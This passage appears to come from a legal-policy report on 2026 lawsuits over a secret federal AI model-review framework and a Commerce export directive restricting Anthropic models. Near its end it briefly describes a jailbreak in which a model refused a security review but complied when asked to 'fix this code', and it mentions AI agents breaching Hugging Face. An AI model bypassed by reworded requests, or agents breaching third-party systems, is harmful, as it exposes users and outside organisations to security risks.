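Consent can justify the framework only to the companies that gave it, not to their customers and smaller competitors, most of whom have never seen the terms. On 1 September 2026 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, sued four federal agencies to obtain those terms under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. The case, *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, was filed in the federal district court in Washington.

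The judge in a FOIA case decides which records the agencies must release and how quickly, not whether the programme is lawful. But Protect Democracy's reasons for wanting the records together form a broader argument against running the framework in private.

### Whether the framework works as regulation

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes the events since June as a "secret de facto regulatory regime". It argues that if officials help decide which models reach the market, when, and which customers get them first, they are regulating that market, whatever they call the arrangement. Regulation normally comes with checks, which depend on people being able to read the rules. When the rules are secret, Congress can't oversee the programme, courts can't identify the decisions they would review, and a company left off the list of trusted partners can't learn why. The public also can't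 tell whether officials chose the partners for security reasons or as a favour.

The point about checks is persuasive even if the framework is entirely voluntary for developers. Early access to a frontier model is a commercial advantage, so a company that doesn't get it has good reason to want to know the criteria.

It is harder to show that the framework amounts to regulation. Trump's order disclaims any licensing requirement, as the law firm Latham & Watkins stressed to clients in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. Protect Democracy argues that the June directive, OpenAI's limited release of its models, GOLD EAGLE and the framework together form a regime, but only the directive legally bound anyone.

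OpenAI's limited release is better evidence that a government request can have the effect of an order. However, Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government. It makes this claim "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use when they think something is true but can't yet prove it. The framework's text might help settle the matter, since it could show what happens to a developer that refuses.

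In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy says that frontier models should undergo rigorous safety and security tests. But it objects to trusting this administration to run them unobserved. In its records request, it cited Wall Street Journal reporting that Trump takes a close interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. It worried that donations could affect how officials treat AI companies, though it offered no evidence that they had.

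### What Protect Democracy asked for

The organisation sent nearly identical requests to the four agencies on 7 August, four days after a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete. The version addressed to BIS, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), lists six categories of records. Three concern the framework and three concern GOLD EAGLE:

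- the full text of the framework, and the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE;
- records identifying the companies that are participating in each programme, or that officials invited or considered;
- records identifying the legal authority for each.

Protect Democracy told the court that it was not asking for the classified benchmarks or the threshold for a covered frontier model. This removes the government's easiest objection, that the material is classified.

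Protect Democracy also did not ask for records about the June directive, although the directive features heavily in the lawsuit. Those records would include the Commerce Department's reasons for restricting the two Anthropic models and the annex of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5. Protect Democracy could therefore win everything it asked for and still not learn why Commerce acted in June. The requests don't separately mention trusted partners either, so the agencies could dispute whether a company that only uses a model early is "participating" in the framework.

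The choice of agencies may also cause problems. FOIA doesn't reach the president's immediate staff, but it covers some offices in the White House complex, and Protect Democracy sued two of them, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Treasury is an obvious defendant, given its role in both programmes. BIS is less obvious, since it has no part in model review and may have few of these records. Protect Democracy did not sue the NSA or NIST, which do have roles.

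When Protect Democracy sued, none of the four had released anything. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026) sets out their replies. El-Mallawany is the Protect Democracy lawyer who sent the requests.

| Agency | Response by 1 September |
|---|---|
| ONCD | Emailed on 17 August that it would respond "in more than 20 days due to limited resources"; did not mention expedited processing; had not answered an appeal sent the next day |
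| OSTP | Wrote on 17 August that it could not accept a request sent as an attachment; Protect Democracy pasted the text into an email on 25 August |
| BIS | No reply beyond an automated confirmation from the government's FOIA website |
| Treasury | No reply |

An agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to expedite a request and 20 working days to decide the request itself. BIS and Treasury had missed the ten-day deadline. ONCD had emailed on the last day, and Protect Democracy treats that email as a refusal. OSTP was not yet late, because its ten days had restarted on 25 August and ran until 4 September. Protect Democracy acknowledged in its legal memorandum that the 20 working days for the other three agencies also ended on 4 September. On 1 September it therefore had a ripe claim against three agencies over expedited processing, but its claim for the records themselves was a few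 days early.

### How a request gets to the front of the queue

Agencies generally handle FOIA requests in the order they arrive, and a complicated one can take months or years. Congress allows a requester to have a request handled sooner by showing a "compelling need". One way is to show that delay could endanger someone's life or safety. Protect Democracy chose the other way, which requires that the requester's main activity is spreading information and that there is an urgency to inform the public about something the government is doing. Judges in the same court have twice accepted that Protect Democracy meets the first requirement, so the argument is about urgency.

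The leading case is *Al-Fayed v. CIA*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2001. Mohamed Al-Fayed's son Dodi had died with Princess Diana in the 1997 Paris car crash, and he wanted American intelligence records about it quickly. The court considered:

1. whether the request concerned "a matter of current exigency to the American public";
2. whether a delayed response would compromise a significant recognised interest;
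3. whether the request concerned federal government activity.

Al-Fayed lost, largely because the events were years old and no longer part of an unfolding story. The court also noted that Congress wanted agencies to apply the category narrowly, since moving one request forward delays others.

Protect Democracy easily meets the requirement that its request concern federal activity, and it probably meets the requirement of current exigency. Judges often treat heavy news coverage as a sign of exigency, and the framework has had plenty. In 2019 a judge in the same court also allowed a claim for expedited processing of records from a new national commission on AI to go ahead. It is harder for Protect Democracy to show what the public would lose by waiting.

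It matters more because Protect Democracy asked for a preliminary injunction, an order made early in a case to prevent harm that a later ruling couldn't repair. The organisation conceded that such orders are uncommon in FOIA cases. The precedents it cited mostly involve information that would lose its value after a particular event. Judges have ordered faster processing before the end of a census, during an impeachment, and before parts of the Voting Rights Act were due to expire.

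### Three reasons for urgency

One of the three reasons Protect Democracy gave the court in its complaint is the approaching expiry of CISA 2015, which shields companies that contribute to the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse from liability. Protect Democracy says that legislators should know how the clearinghouse works before they vote on renewing the Act. This closely resembles the Voting Rights Act case, because the records will be less useful after the Act's extended expiry date of 11 December. But the argument gives little reason to hurry with the three categories of records about the framework, as opposed to the three about GOLD EAGLE.

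The government had also published more about GOLD EAGLE by the time of the lawsuit than Protect Democracy suggested. El-Mallawany told the court that the government had launched it with a two-page press release and no further written information. But according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a fact sheet on 14 August that described the clearinghouse as a layer that sorts reports and removes duplicates before the reports enter an existing system. The fact sheet explains what the clearinghouse does, but a company or a member of Congress would still want to know who belongs to it and on what terms.

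Protect Democracy argues that the framework itself should be released quickly because developers release new models every few weeks or months. If each one goes through the review, officials may have made several rounds of decisions before an ordinary FOIA request produces anything. There is no final date, though, and a judge may worry that the same reasoning would make almost any continuing programme urgent. Protect Democracy's best answer is a 2006 case about warrantless wiretapping, in which a judge ordered faster processing because the public was debating the programme's legality at the time. Protect Democracy also has to assume that agencies were already using the framework, which was uncertain when it sued.

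The complaint's remaining reason is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had published an independent analysis based on roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. Protect Democracy contrasts these publications with the government's silence, and says outside evaluators can't tell whether the federal review tests for the same kind of failure or whether their own work duplicates it.

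The question is sensible, but the requested records might not answer it. The classified benchmarks probably show what the government tests for, and Protect Democracy deliberately left them out of its request. The framework's text could at most show whether a company has to report such an incident to the government.

FOIA poses another problem for the Hugging Face argument, because it limits a judge reviewing a refusal to expedite to what the agency had before it at the time. Protect Democracy's requests of 7 August did not mention the breach, and the reports came out on 26 August, nine days after ONCD's email. The reports can still help to show irreparable harm, but it is doubtful that ONCD acted wrongly by not considering them.

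### The harm described by outsiders

Protect Democracy supported its motion with declarations, written statements made under penalty of perjury, from five people outside the organisation. In its memorandum, it gave the needs of investors and businesses as the third reason for urgency and included the Hugging Face breach in its argument about the pace of releases. The declarations describe several kinds of harm and are not equally useful in a FOIA case.

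The lost opportunity to report on the framework is the harm closest to what FOIA protects. Hendrix (2026), in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, said that reporters at Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication he edits, have to rely on anonymous sources and on officials' descriptions of a document that no journalist has seen. They can't check those descriptions against the text or find out whether officials have favoured insiders and donors. Hendrix said he was not claiming that they had.

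California's legislature was considering Senate Bill 813, which would create a state commission to designate independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems. Developers would not have to use them. Becker (2026) said in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* that the state standards could overlap with the federal framework, and that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". He was also concerned about preemption, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. An unpublished, voluntary framework would be a weak basis for preemption, but legislators can't judge the risk properly without reading the framework.

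Becker signed on 30 August and urged disclosure before the session's final votes, but California's constitution generally bars the legislature from passing bills after 31 August in an even-numbered year. Protect Democracy filed the next day. Unless SB 813 fell under an exception, such as the one for urgent bills, the vote Becker wanted to inform was already over. The timing doesn't affect his other argument, that the state would need the framework while putting any new law into effect.

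For businesses, the harm is mostly that they can't plan. Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, says his company, Legion LegalTech, builds litigation software on frontier models. He learned of the June directive when Fable 5 stopped working in the middle of a development session. He now has to decide whether to take engineers on his small team off the main product to build backups in case it happens again. All of his software developers except himself are in Canada, so he also wants to know whether the framework restricts access by nationality.

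Rothrock could use the framework's text to answer some of this. He could not use it to learn when Commerce might shut off another model under export law, because the framework does not cover that power. In mid-June, he had already requested records about the export restrictions. The first agency to reply took 58 days to refuse expedited processing, nearly six times the statutory limit. That delay may be the most useful fact in his declaration, because it shows how little Protect Democracy could expect from the ordinary process.

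Two investors made a similar complaint. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, Chavez (2026) said that he can invest under strict rules but not unknown ones, and that his firm, super{set}, was about to finance two new AI companies. Griff Bohm of Juniper Ventures, quoted in Protect Democracy's memorandum, funds companies that test AI systems and certify their safety. He is perhaps the more persuasive of the two because he supports government review before release, but he worries that these companies can't design products around a standard they haven't read. Some of what they need, however, is probably in the classified tests.

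Chavez also argued that secrecy favours established companies because they know the rules and start-ups don't. That is plausible, but it is unclear which companies have been left out. Forlini reported that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the White House meeting on 4 August, while Gold (2026) wrote in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from their talks. Both could be true if the government invited a few small firms and ignored the rest.

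Rothrock went beyond the public evidence when he described about 100 approved organisations as receiving covered models before release. The figure appears to come from the annex to Lutnick's 26 June letter about Mythos 5. Nothing public shows that the annex became the framework's list of trusted partners.

To get an injunction, Protect Democracy has to show irreparable harm to itself. Its harm is losing the chance to inform a debate while people can still act on the information. The investors' and Rothrock's losses are relevant to whether an injunction would serve the public interest, but Protect Democracy can't use them to show its own harm.

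### The White House's answer

The administration's best-known reply is the White House official's remark in August that it need not broadcast everything that is unclassified. Agencies do hold enormous amounts of unclassified material that they never publish, but once someone requests a record under FOIA, the agency has to release it or find an exemption that applies. None of the nine exemptions covers a general reluctance to publish, and the exemption for classified information is unavailable if the framework is unclassified.

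FOIA requires agencies to publish some material without being asked, including their general policies and rules that apply to the public at large. Protect Democracy did not sue under that provision. The government could respond to such a claim by arguing that the framework is not a general policy because it is an offer to a small group of companies, but that argument would be hard to reconcile with the framework's use in deciding who gets a major product first.

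ONCD's explanation that it lacked the resources to search is somewhat reasonable for records of which companies officials "considered", because these could be scattered across many people's emails. It is unconvincing for the framework itself, because somebody knew where that document was when White House staff showed it to companies on 4 August.

Cooper and colleagues noted that the order's protections would matter to developers worried that public disclosure requests could expose their models. That concern supports withholding what a company submits for review. But Protect Democracy asked for the rules and the participants' names, and publishing the review procedure need not reveal anything about a particular model.

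Many of the administration's potential allies think it could publish more. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by 28 organisations, asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework. The signatories included the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute, as well as Public Citizen and Common Cause. They accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but said the government had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

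### Congress and other requesters

The coalition sent copies of its letter to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, arguing that Congress needed the framework while it considered its own legislation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already called the decision not to publish the framework "disappointing", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The House members who wrote to Lutnick in June, before the framework existed, had asked about export controls.

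Congress doesn't have to rely on FOIA. The statute's exemptions don't authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress, and a committee can subpoena documents, though none is known to have subpoenaed the framework. This weakens the complaint that Congress can't oversee the programme, since the majority may have chosen not to press the White House. Minority members who want the text have far less leverage.

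Like Protect Democracy, Sam Hammond, AI policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a FOIA request for the framework. He told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the other agencies "do not have executive privilege" and that final decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". His claim about final decisions is stronger than his claim about privilege, because agencies can sometimes withhold communications with the president's advisers.

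ONCD was also facing a FOIA lawsuit over unrelated records. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, had sued the office's director in February (*Complaint*, 2026) after the office expressly refused to expedite a request in December 2025. In Protect Democracy's case, the office never used the word "expedited", so the judge would first have to accept that an email about limited resources amounted to a refusal.

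### The docket since September

Protect Democracy filed its motion for an injunction on the same day as its complaint. In *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked the court to order each agency to expedite the request, finish its search by 15 September, and release the records by 30 September. The agencies would also have to provide a Vaughn index by 30 September, describing each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. The motion included a draft order with those dates.

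The case moved more slowly than Protect Democracy wanted. On 15 September, the date by which it had wanted the searches finished, the two sides filed a joint status report that narrowed the request. The government responded on 30 October, a month after the proposed deadline for the records.

No ruling on the injunction is known as of early December 2026, so whether the request meets the *Al-Fayed* test is still undecided. The court may never decide it, because under FOIA a judge can no longer review a refusal to expedite once the agency has responded completely to the request. After that, the parties can argue only about whether the agency searched properly and what it withheld.

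## The users' challenge to the June shutdown, and why no court ruled on it

Protect Democracy's lawsuit may bring out records of what federal officials have done, but it can't undo those actions. Legion LegalTech Corp., an Anthropic customer, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June 2026 and asked a judge to cancel the June directive, issued eleven days earlier. Commerce withdrew the directive a week after the suit was filed, before any judge had ruled, and Legion dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, in early July.

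### Legion's complaint

Legion, a San Jose start-up, makes drafting software for litigators. Its founder, Arthur Rothrock, later gave a declaration in the records lawsuit. According to the company's website, quoted in Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*, a lawyer uploads case documents and gets draft pleadings, discovery papers and motions "in minutes".

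When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, two of Legion's engineers were building software with it and Rothrock was using it on four large projects. The directive covered the engineers because they work from Canada. Rothrock lost access only because Anthropic had disabled the model for everyone.

Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. That seems overstated, since Fable 5 had been on sale for just over three days and Legion had not yet launched a product that depended on it. In his declaration two months later, Rothrock described the loss more modestly as a "compounding competitive injury". He also said that changing models mid-project delays development by weeks, which is a real setback for a very small team.

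Legion alleged that the directive went beyond three statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026):

- **The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).** Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud, as reported in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* (2026).
- **The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).** This 1977 law lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not cited it, so Legion was probably trying to close off a fallback.
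- **The Administrative Procedure Act (APA).** This is the general law under which people ask courts to set aside federal agencies' decisions as unlawful or arbitrary.

Legion also said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which helped show what it had lost. It argued that the ability to review code and find flaws, which had reportedly prompted the directive, was common to all frontier models. Rothrock later cited OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a model that could do the same and that Commerce had not acted against. MLex's summary mentions no constitutional claim.

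Legion wanted the judge to vacate the directive and, in the meantime, to stop the government from enforcing it. According to early reports, including The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion planned to ask for that temporary order, but Rothrock says Legion had filed the motion with the complaint.

Anthropic did not join the lawsuit. While it negotiated with Commerce, it said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Rothrock was more worried about the precedent and asked, in comments carried by Business Standard, what would stop the government from treating OpenAI or another developer the same way.

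Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, seven of the 60 days the federal government normally has to answer a complaint had passed. On 7 July, Sawicki (2026) reported for Law360, a legal news service, that Legion had dropped its claims.

### Suing over an order sent to someone else

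Legion would first have had to prove standing, the right to bring the case. A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would likely repair. Causation is harder to prove when the plaintiff's loss depends on how another company reacted to the government, and Lutnick had addressed the directive to Anthropic.

Legion addressed this in its complaint, arguing that "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access" because it was obeying a command backed by penalties. That is a good argument for the engineers in Canada, whom the directive plainly covered. It is a little weaker for Legion's American staff, because the directive did not bar Americans and the government could have argued that Anthropic chose to cut them off.

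Legion would probably have won this argument too. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that a plaintiff can rely on how government action will predictably affect other people's decisions. A worldwide shutdown was predictable if Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Court let fuel producers challenge the approval of emissions rules that bound only carmakers, because the rules would reduce fuel sales.

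Users of an online service have also won a similar case. In 2020, after Commerce tried to restrict TikTok, three people who made videos on the app persuaded a federal judge in Philadelphia to block the restrictions. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after Commerce withdrew the directive, which suggests that a ruling against the directive would have helped Legion.

A foreign customer would have had fewer grounds for a challenge than Legion, which, as an American company, could have raised constitutional claims of its own. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, so a Canadian company in Legion's position could have argued only that Commerce had broken a statute.

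### What Congress left for judges to review

Legion's APA claim faced a more serious obstacle. Section 4821 of title 50, *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from most of the APA, including its rules on public notice and comment (section 553) and its whole chapter on judicial review (sections 701 to 706). The subchapter contains Commerce's main export-control powers, including the emerging-technology provision that Lutnick cited. The exemption has two exceptions, but both concern the procedures for penalties and neither would have helped a customer.

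Congress had used almost the same wording in the Export Administration Act of 1979 (U.S. Code, *Title 50, Appendix*). The National Academies, which advise the government on science and technology, noted that this was the only major export-control statute to exempt Commerce from judicial review under the APA. Congress kept the exemption when it wrote ECRA in 2018.

The APA exemption took away what may have been Legion's most persuasive argument, that if less capable models could find the same software flaws, it was odd to shut down only Anthropic's. Under the APA, a judge could have asked Commerce to explain the difference in treatment and set the directive aside if the explanation made no sense. Because of the exemption, the directive could stand without a sensible explanation as long as Commerce had the power to issue it.

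IEEPA contains no comparable exemption, which may be another reason Legion mentioned that statute. In the TikTok cases, judges reviewed Commerce's restrictions under both IEEPA and the APA. IEEPA also exempts "information" and "informational materials", as the U.S. government acknowledged in *Governments Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a brief in a lawsuit over sanctions on the International Criminal Court. Judges have enforced the Act's limits, most recently in the *Learning Resources* tariff ruling, which the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2026) cited in a later complaint. But the IEEPA claim could help Legion only if the government had relied on IEEPA, and the directive relied on ECRA.

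That left two kinds of claim. The first was that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, wholly outside its legal powers. Courts can hear such a claim even when the APA does not apply, but the plaintiff must show more than a misreading of the law. The agency must have plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory statutory prohibition. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a long, desperate throw at the end of an American football game.

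The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected two such claims under ECRA in 2022. FedEx objected to being punished for carrying packages when it didn't know that shipping them broke export rules. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker, objected to Commerce blacklisting it over alleged forced labour. Neither company could point to anything in the statute that clearly forbade what Commerce had done.

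Legion would have had the same difficulty. Persuading a judge that ECRA was better read as not covering cloud access would not have been enough. Lawfare, which covers national security law, found "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the directive, and the government might not have needed much more.

The strongest support for Legion's case was the poor fit between the directive and the rule that Lutnick cited. The rule concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick restricted access for all foreign nationals and did not explain which intelligence uses he had in mind, as Harvard Law Review noted. Commerce usually uses "is informed" letters more narrowly. Just Security, another national security law site, said Commerce uses them fairly regularly for exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Still,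 even if the letter was unusually broad, Congress may not have clearly prohibited it.

The other kind of claim is constitutional. Courts presume that Congress has not barred constitutional claims unless it says so very clearly, and section 4821 mentions only the APA. Congress used stronger language in the law on foreign investment, under which the president's orders blocking a deal "shall not be subject to judicial review". Even under that law, the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) that a company ordered to sell its wind farms had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

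Anthropic could have made a similar argument about due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the government takes away liberty or property, because Lutnick's letter gave the company no details of the security concern. Legion's due process claim would have been weaker. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, even though they might have to move, because the government had acted against the home and affected the residents only indirectly. Legion could also have tried a free-speech claim, which raises the question of whether a model's answers are protected speech.

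### How far judges defer on national security

A judge who reached these claims would still have had to decide how much to trust the government's account of the danger. In 2026, two courts disagreed about this in another dispute involving Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the secretary of defence labelled it a "supply chain risk".

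In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. She found that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism and "not based on a credible threat", in the words of Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's parallel case on 25 September. It held that the secretary had acted reasonably and had not violated the company's constitutional rights, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that the panel was divided, and its *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

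The D.C. Circuit's decision matters more for a case like Legion's, because trial judges in Washington must follow it. The government can still lose there. In *Luokung Technology Corp. v. Department of Defense* (2021), the federal trial court in Washington granted a preliminary injunction to a Chinese mapping company that the Pentagon had labelled a military company. But the judge in that case could examine the Pentagon's evidence under the APA, and section 4821 would have kept Legion's judge from examining Commerce's evidence that way.

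The disputes also differ in the government's apparent motive. Judge Lin could infer retaliation from a record of threats and public statements. No comparable evidence has become public about the June directive, which followed a report of an actual jailbreak.

### What happens when the government withdraws

Federal courts can decide only live disputes. If the government withdraws an order while someone is suing over it, the case may become moot, meaning a ruling would have nothing left to change. Under the "voluntary cessation" exception, the case continues unless the defendant shows that the conduct it stopped can't reasonably be expected to happen again. Without this exception, a defendant could stop whenever it looked likely to lose and start again once the case was over.

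Two older export-control cases show how courts have handled this. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), a company challenged the State Department's policy of refusing it licences to export arms. It lost in the trial court and appealed. On 6 April 2007, the department wrote that it would end the policy in 14 days and consider future applications one by one. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot because the company had shown no continuing harm and had pointed to nothing suggesting that the department would bring the policy back.

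The appeals court also vacated the lower court's ruling for the government, so the company could no longer seek to overturn it. The court did not resolve the broader question of whether the APA applied to arms-export licences at all. Legion would have raised a similar question about section 4821, though this case arose under a different export statute.

*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023) was a dispute over computer files for 3D-printing guns. The State Department had treated putting the files online as a possible export. During the lawsuit, a new rule moved most of the files from State Department to Commerce Department control. Judge Robert Pitman, in Texas, found the claims against the State Department moot. The Commerce Department still controlled the files, but the plaintiffs had not sued that department.

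Pitman rejected the voluntary-cessation argument because the State Department had published its rule ten months before the plaintiffs added the department to the case. He also presumed that officials act in good faith. For completeness, he considered whether the department had made a commitment about its future conduct, whether its timing was suspicious and whether it was still defending the old policy, and he found that all three factors supported mootness.

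Legion would have done better on each of these points. Lutnick ended the directive a week after Legion sued, by letter rather than by formal rule, and BIS could impose another one in the same way. The head of BIS later defended the lack of an interagency review, according to S&P Global, which gives little reason to think he considered the directive a mistake. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute argued that an export order used this way becomes a standing policy tool for this administration and later ones.

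The law has also become more favourable to Legion since Pitman's decision. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List and said it would not put him back based on what it then knew. A unanimous Supreme Court held that this did not make his case moot, because the government might list him again for doing the same things. The Court held the government to the same demanding standard as private defendants.

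The government could reasonably have replied that the lawsuit had nothing to do with the withdrawal, because its talks with Anthropic began before Legion sued. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier to block the jailbreak, so a repeat would require a new security problem, a new directive and a model that Legion was using. The last condition would be easy to meet, because Legion tests and builds on all the leading models.

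A judge might well have found that the case was not moot, but Legion had little left to gain from it. It had Fable 5 back, and even after a favourable ruling on mootness it would still have had to win the much harder *ultra vires* claim. It also had no easy way to recover money for the 18 days. The APA does not provide for damages, and Legion's contract was with Anthropic, not the government. The Supreme Court held in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government owed no compensation to a buyer after requisitioning the steel the buyer had contracted for.

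Legion withdrew the case, so no judge had to decide whether it was moot. A plaintiff who drops a case before the government has answered can normally file it again, so Legion could return to court if Commerce issued a similar directive.

### Who could sue over the framework

A lawsuit over the voluntary framework would avoid some of these problems. Executive Order 14409 does not rest on ECRA, so section 4821 would not block a claim under the APA. But the APA allows challenges only to "final agency action", meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. The president is not an agency for this purpose, so a plaintiff would have to challenge an action by the NSA, Treasury or another agency under the order. As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on such a claim.

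**A developer that takes part** would have the best evidence, because it would know what officials had asked for. But it would have agreed to the review, so to challenge the review itself, it would have to prove that refusing would have meant losing something the government had no right to take, and that an agency had made a final decision and not just a request. If the NSA labelled its model a covered frontier model, that would probably not count as final action as long as the label carried no legal duty.

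A participating developer might have a different complaint, such as that officials leaked its model. The order creates no enforceable rights, so the developer would need a signed agreement with the government and proof that officials had broken it. It would also have to sue in the right court. When Defense Distributed claimed $5 million for breach of a settlement, Pitman explained that contract claims against the government for more than $10,000 belong in the Court of Federal Claims.

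**A rival developer** would have to show that the framework put it at a disadvantage. Courts in Washington often accept that a company has standing when an agency's decision exposes it to more competition. That argument is hard to make here because review looks more like a burden than a benefit. A developer that submits its model may have to wait, while a rival that stays out can release immediately. If the rival could have joined and chose not to, the government would say that the rival caused any harm itself.

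The rival would have a stronger case if officials had refused to review its model. It could then try to prove that companies with reviewed models got a valuable benefit that it could not get, such as preference in government contracts or early information about the tests. It would need evidence of both the benefit and the refusal, not just a general suspicion that officials prefer large companies.

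**A firm refused trusted-partner status** has the clearest injury, since its competitors can use a new model before it can. It may not have to prove that it would have been chosen. In a 1993 case about public contracts, the Supreme Court held that being unable to compete on an equal footing was itself an injury, provided the plaintiff was ready and able to compete. The firm would still have to prove that officials, not the developer, had refused it that status. Otherwise, there may be no agency action to challenge.

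The firm should probably apply before it sues. Pitman dismissed the claims about some of the gun files partly because the plaintiffs had never asked the State Department whether it still controlled them. In the International Criminal Court case, the government similarly argued that the plaintiffs could have asked the Treasury Department for guidance or permission. But nobody has published a way to apply. Rothrock said in his declaration that Legion had no way to find out whether its competitors were among the approved organisations, "much less to apply". A judge might excuse a firm from using a procedure that doesn't exist, but its case would be much easier to bring if it had applied in writing and been refused, or even waited a long time without an answer.

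The firm would then have to show that the refusal was unlawful. Under the APA, it could argue that officials applied no consistent criteria or gave no reasons. The government would probably compare trusted-partner status to a security clearance, and the Supreme Court has largely left clearance decisions to the executive branch since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). If the firm had evidence that officials excluded it for its political views, it could bring the kind of retaliation claim that succeeded before Judge Lin, though the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes such a claim harder in Washington.

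The firm would also have little time to get a ruling, because once the developer released the model to everyone, the firm would have the access it had sued for and the government could argue that the case was moot. Courts make another exception for disputes that are too short to litigate and likely to happen again to the same plaintiff. A firm that wanted early access to each new model and had been refused more than once would have a good chance of qualifying.

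## The case for a review power written by Congress

Legion's lawsuit was weak partly because Congress had exempted export-control decisions from most judicial review. A challenge to the voluntary framework would be awkward because Congress has written no rules for reviewing AI models. Several critics of the June directive want a statute that deals with both problems. They accept that the government should be able to test a frontier model and sometimes stop its release, provided the law includes a standard of risk, a procedure and a right of appeal.

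### A power with limits

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thought Commerce had a plausible legal basis for the directive but objected to it as a "standardless export letter" resting on disputed facts and personality conflicts. If the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, he argued, Congress has to supply meaningful standards and a defined process. His argument doesn't depend on whether the directive was lawful, which no court is now likely to decide.

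The administration and Anthropic still disagree about basic facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness in Fable 5 or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details and never genuinely asked it to cooperate, according to Elly Rostoum's article for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

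Rostoum also described the jailbreak, in which researchers gave Fable 5 code with known and deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but went ahead when they asked it to "fix this code". Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to assess the research, concluded that the export controls were harming American cybersecurity. Because Anthropic chose her, her opinion is not an independent finding, but the government has not published a technical finding of its own.

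A statute could at least require officials to write down their reasons. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, supports government oversight of AI. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he asked for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks on it.

Foreign governments have a similar interest in clear rules. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* noted that the directive cut allied governments off from models they were using for security work. A week earlier, Trump had told American agencies to make sure that no company could cut off the US military in the same way. The article cited these policy swings as a reason for a more stable regulatory system.

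### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

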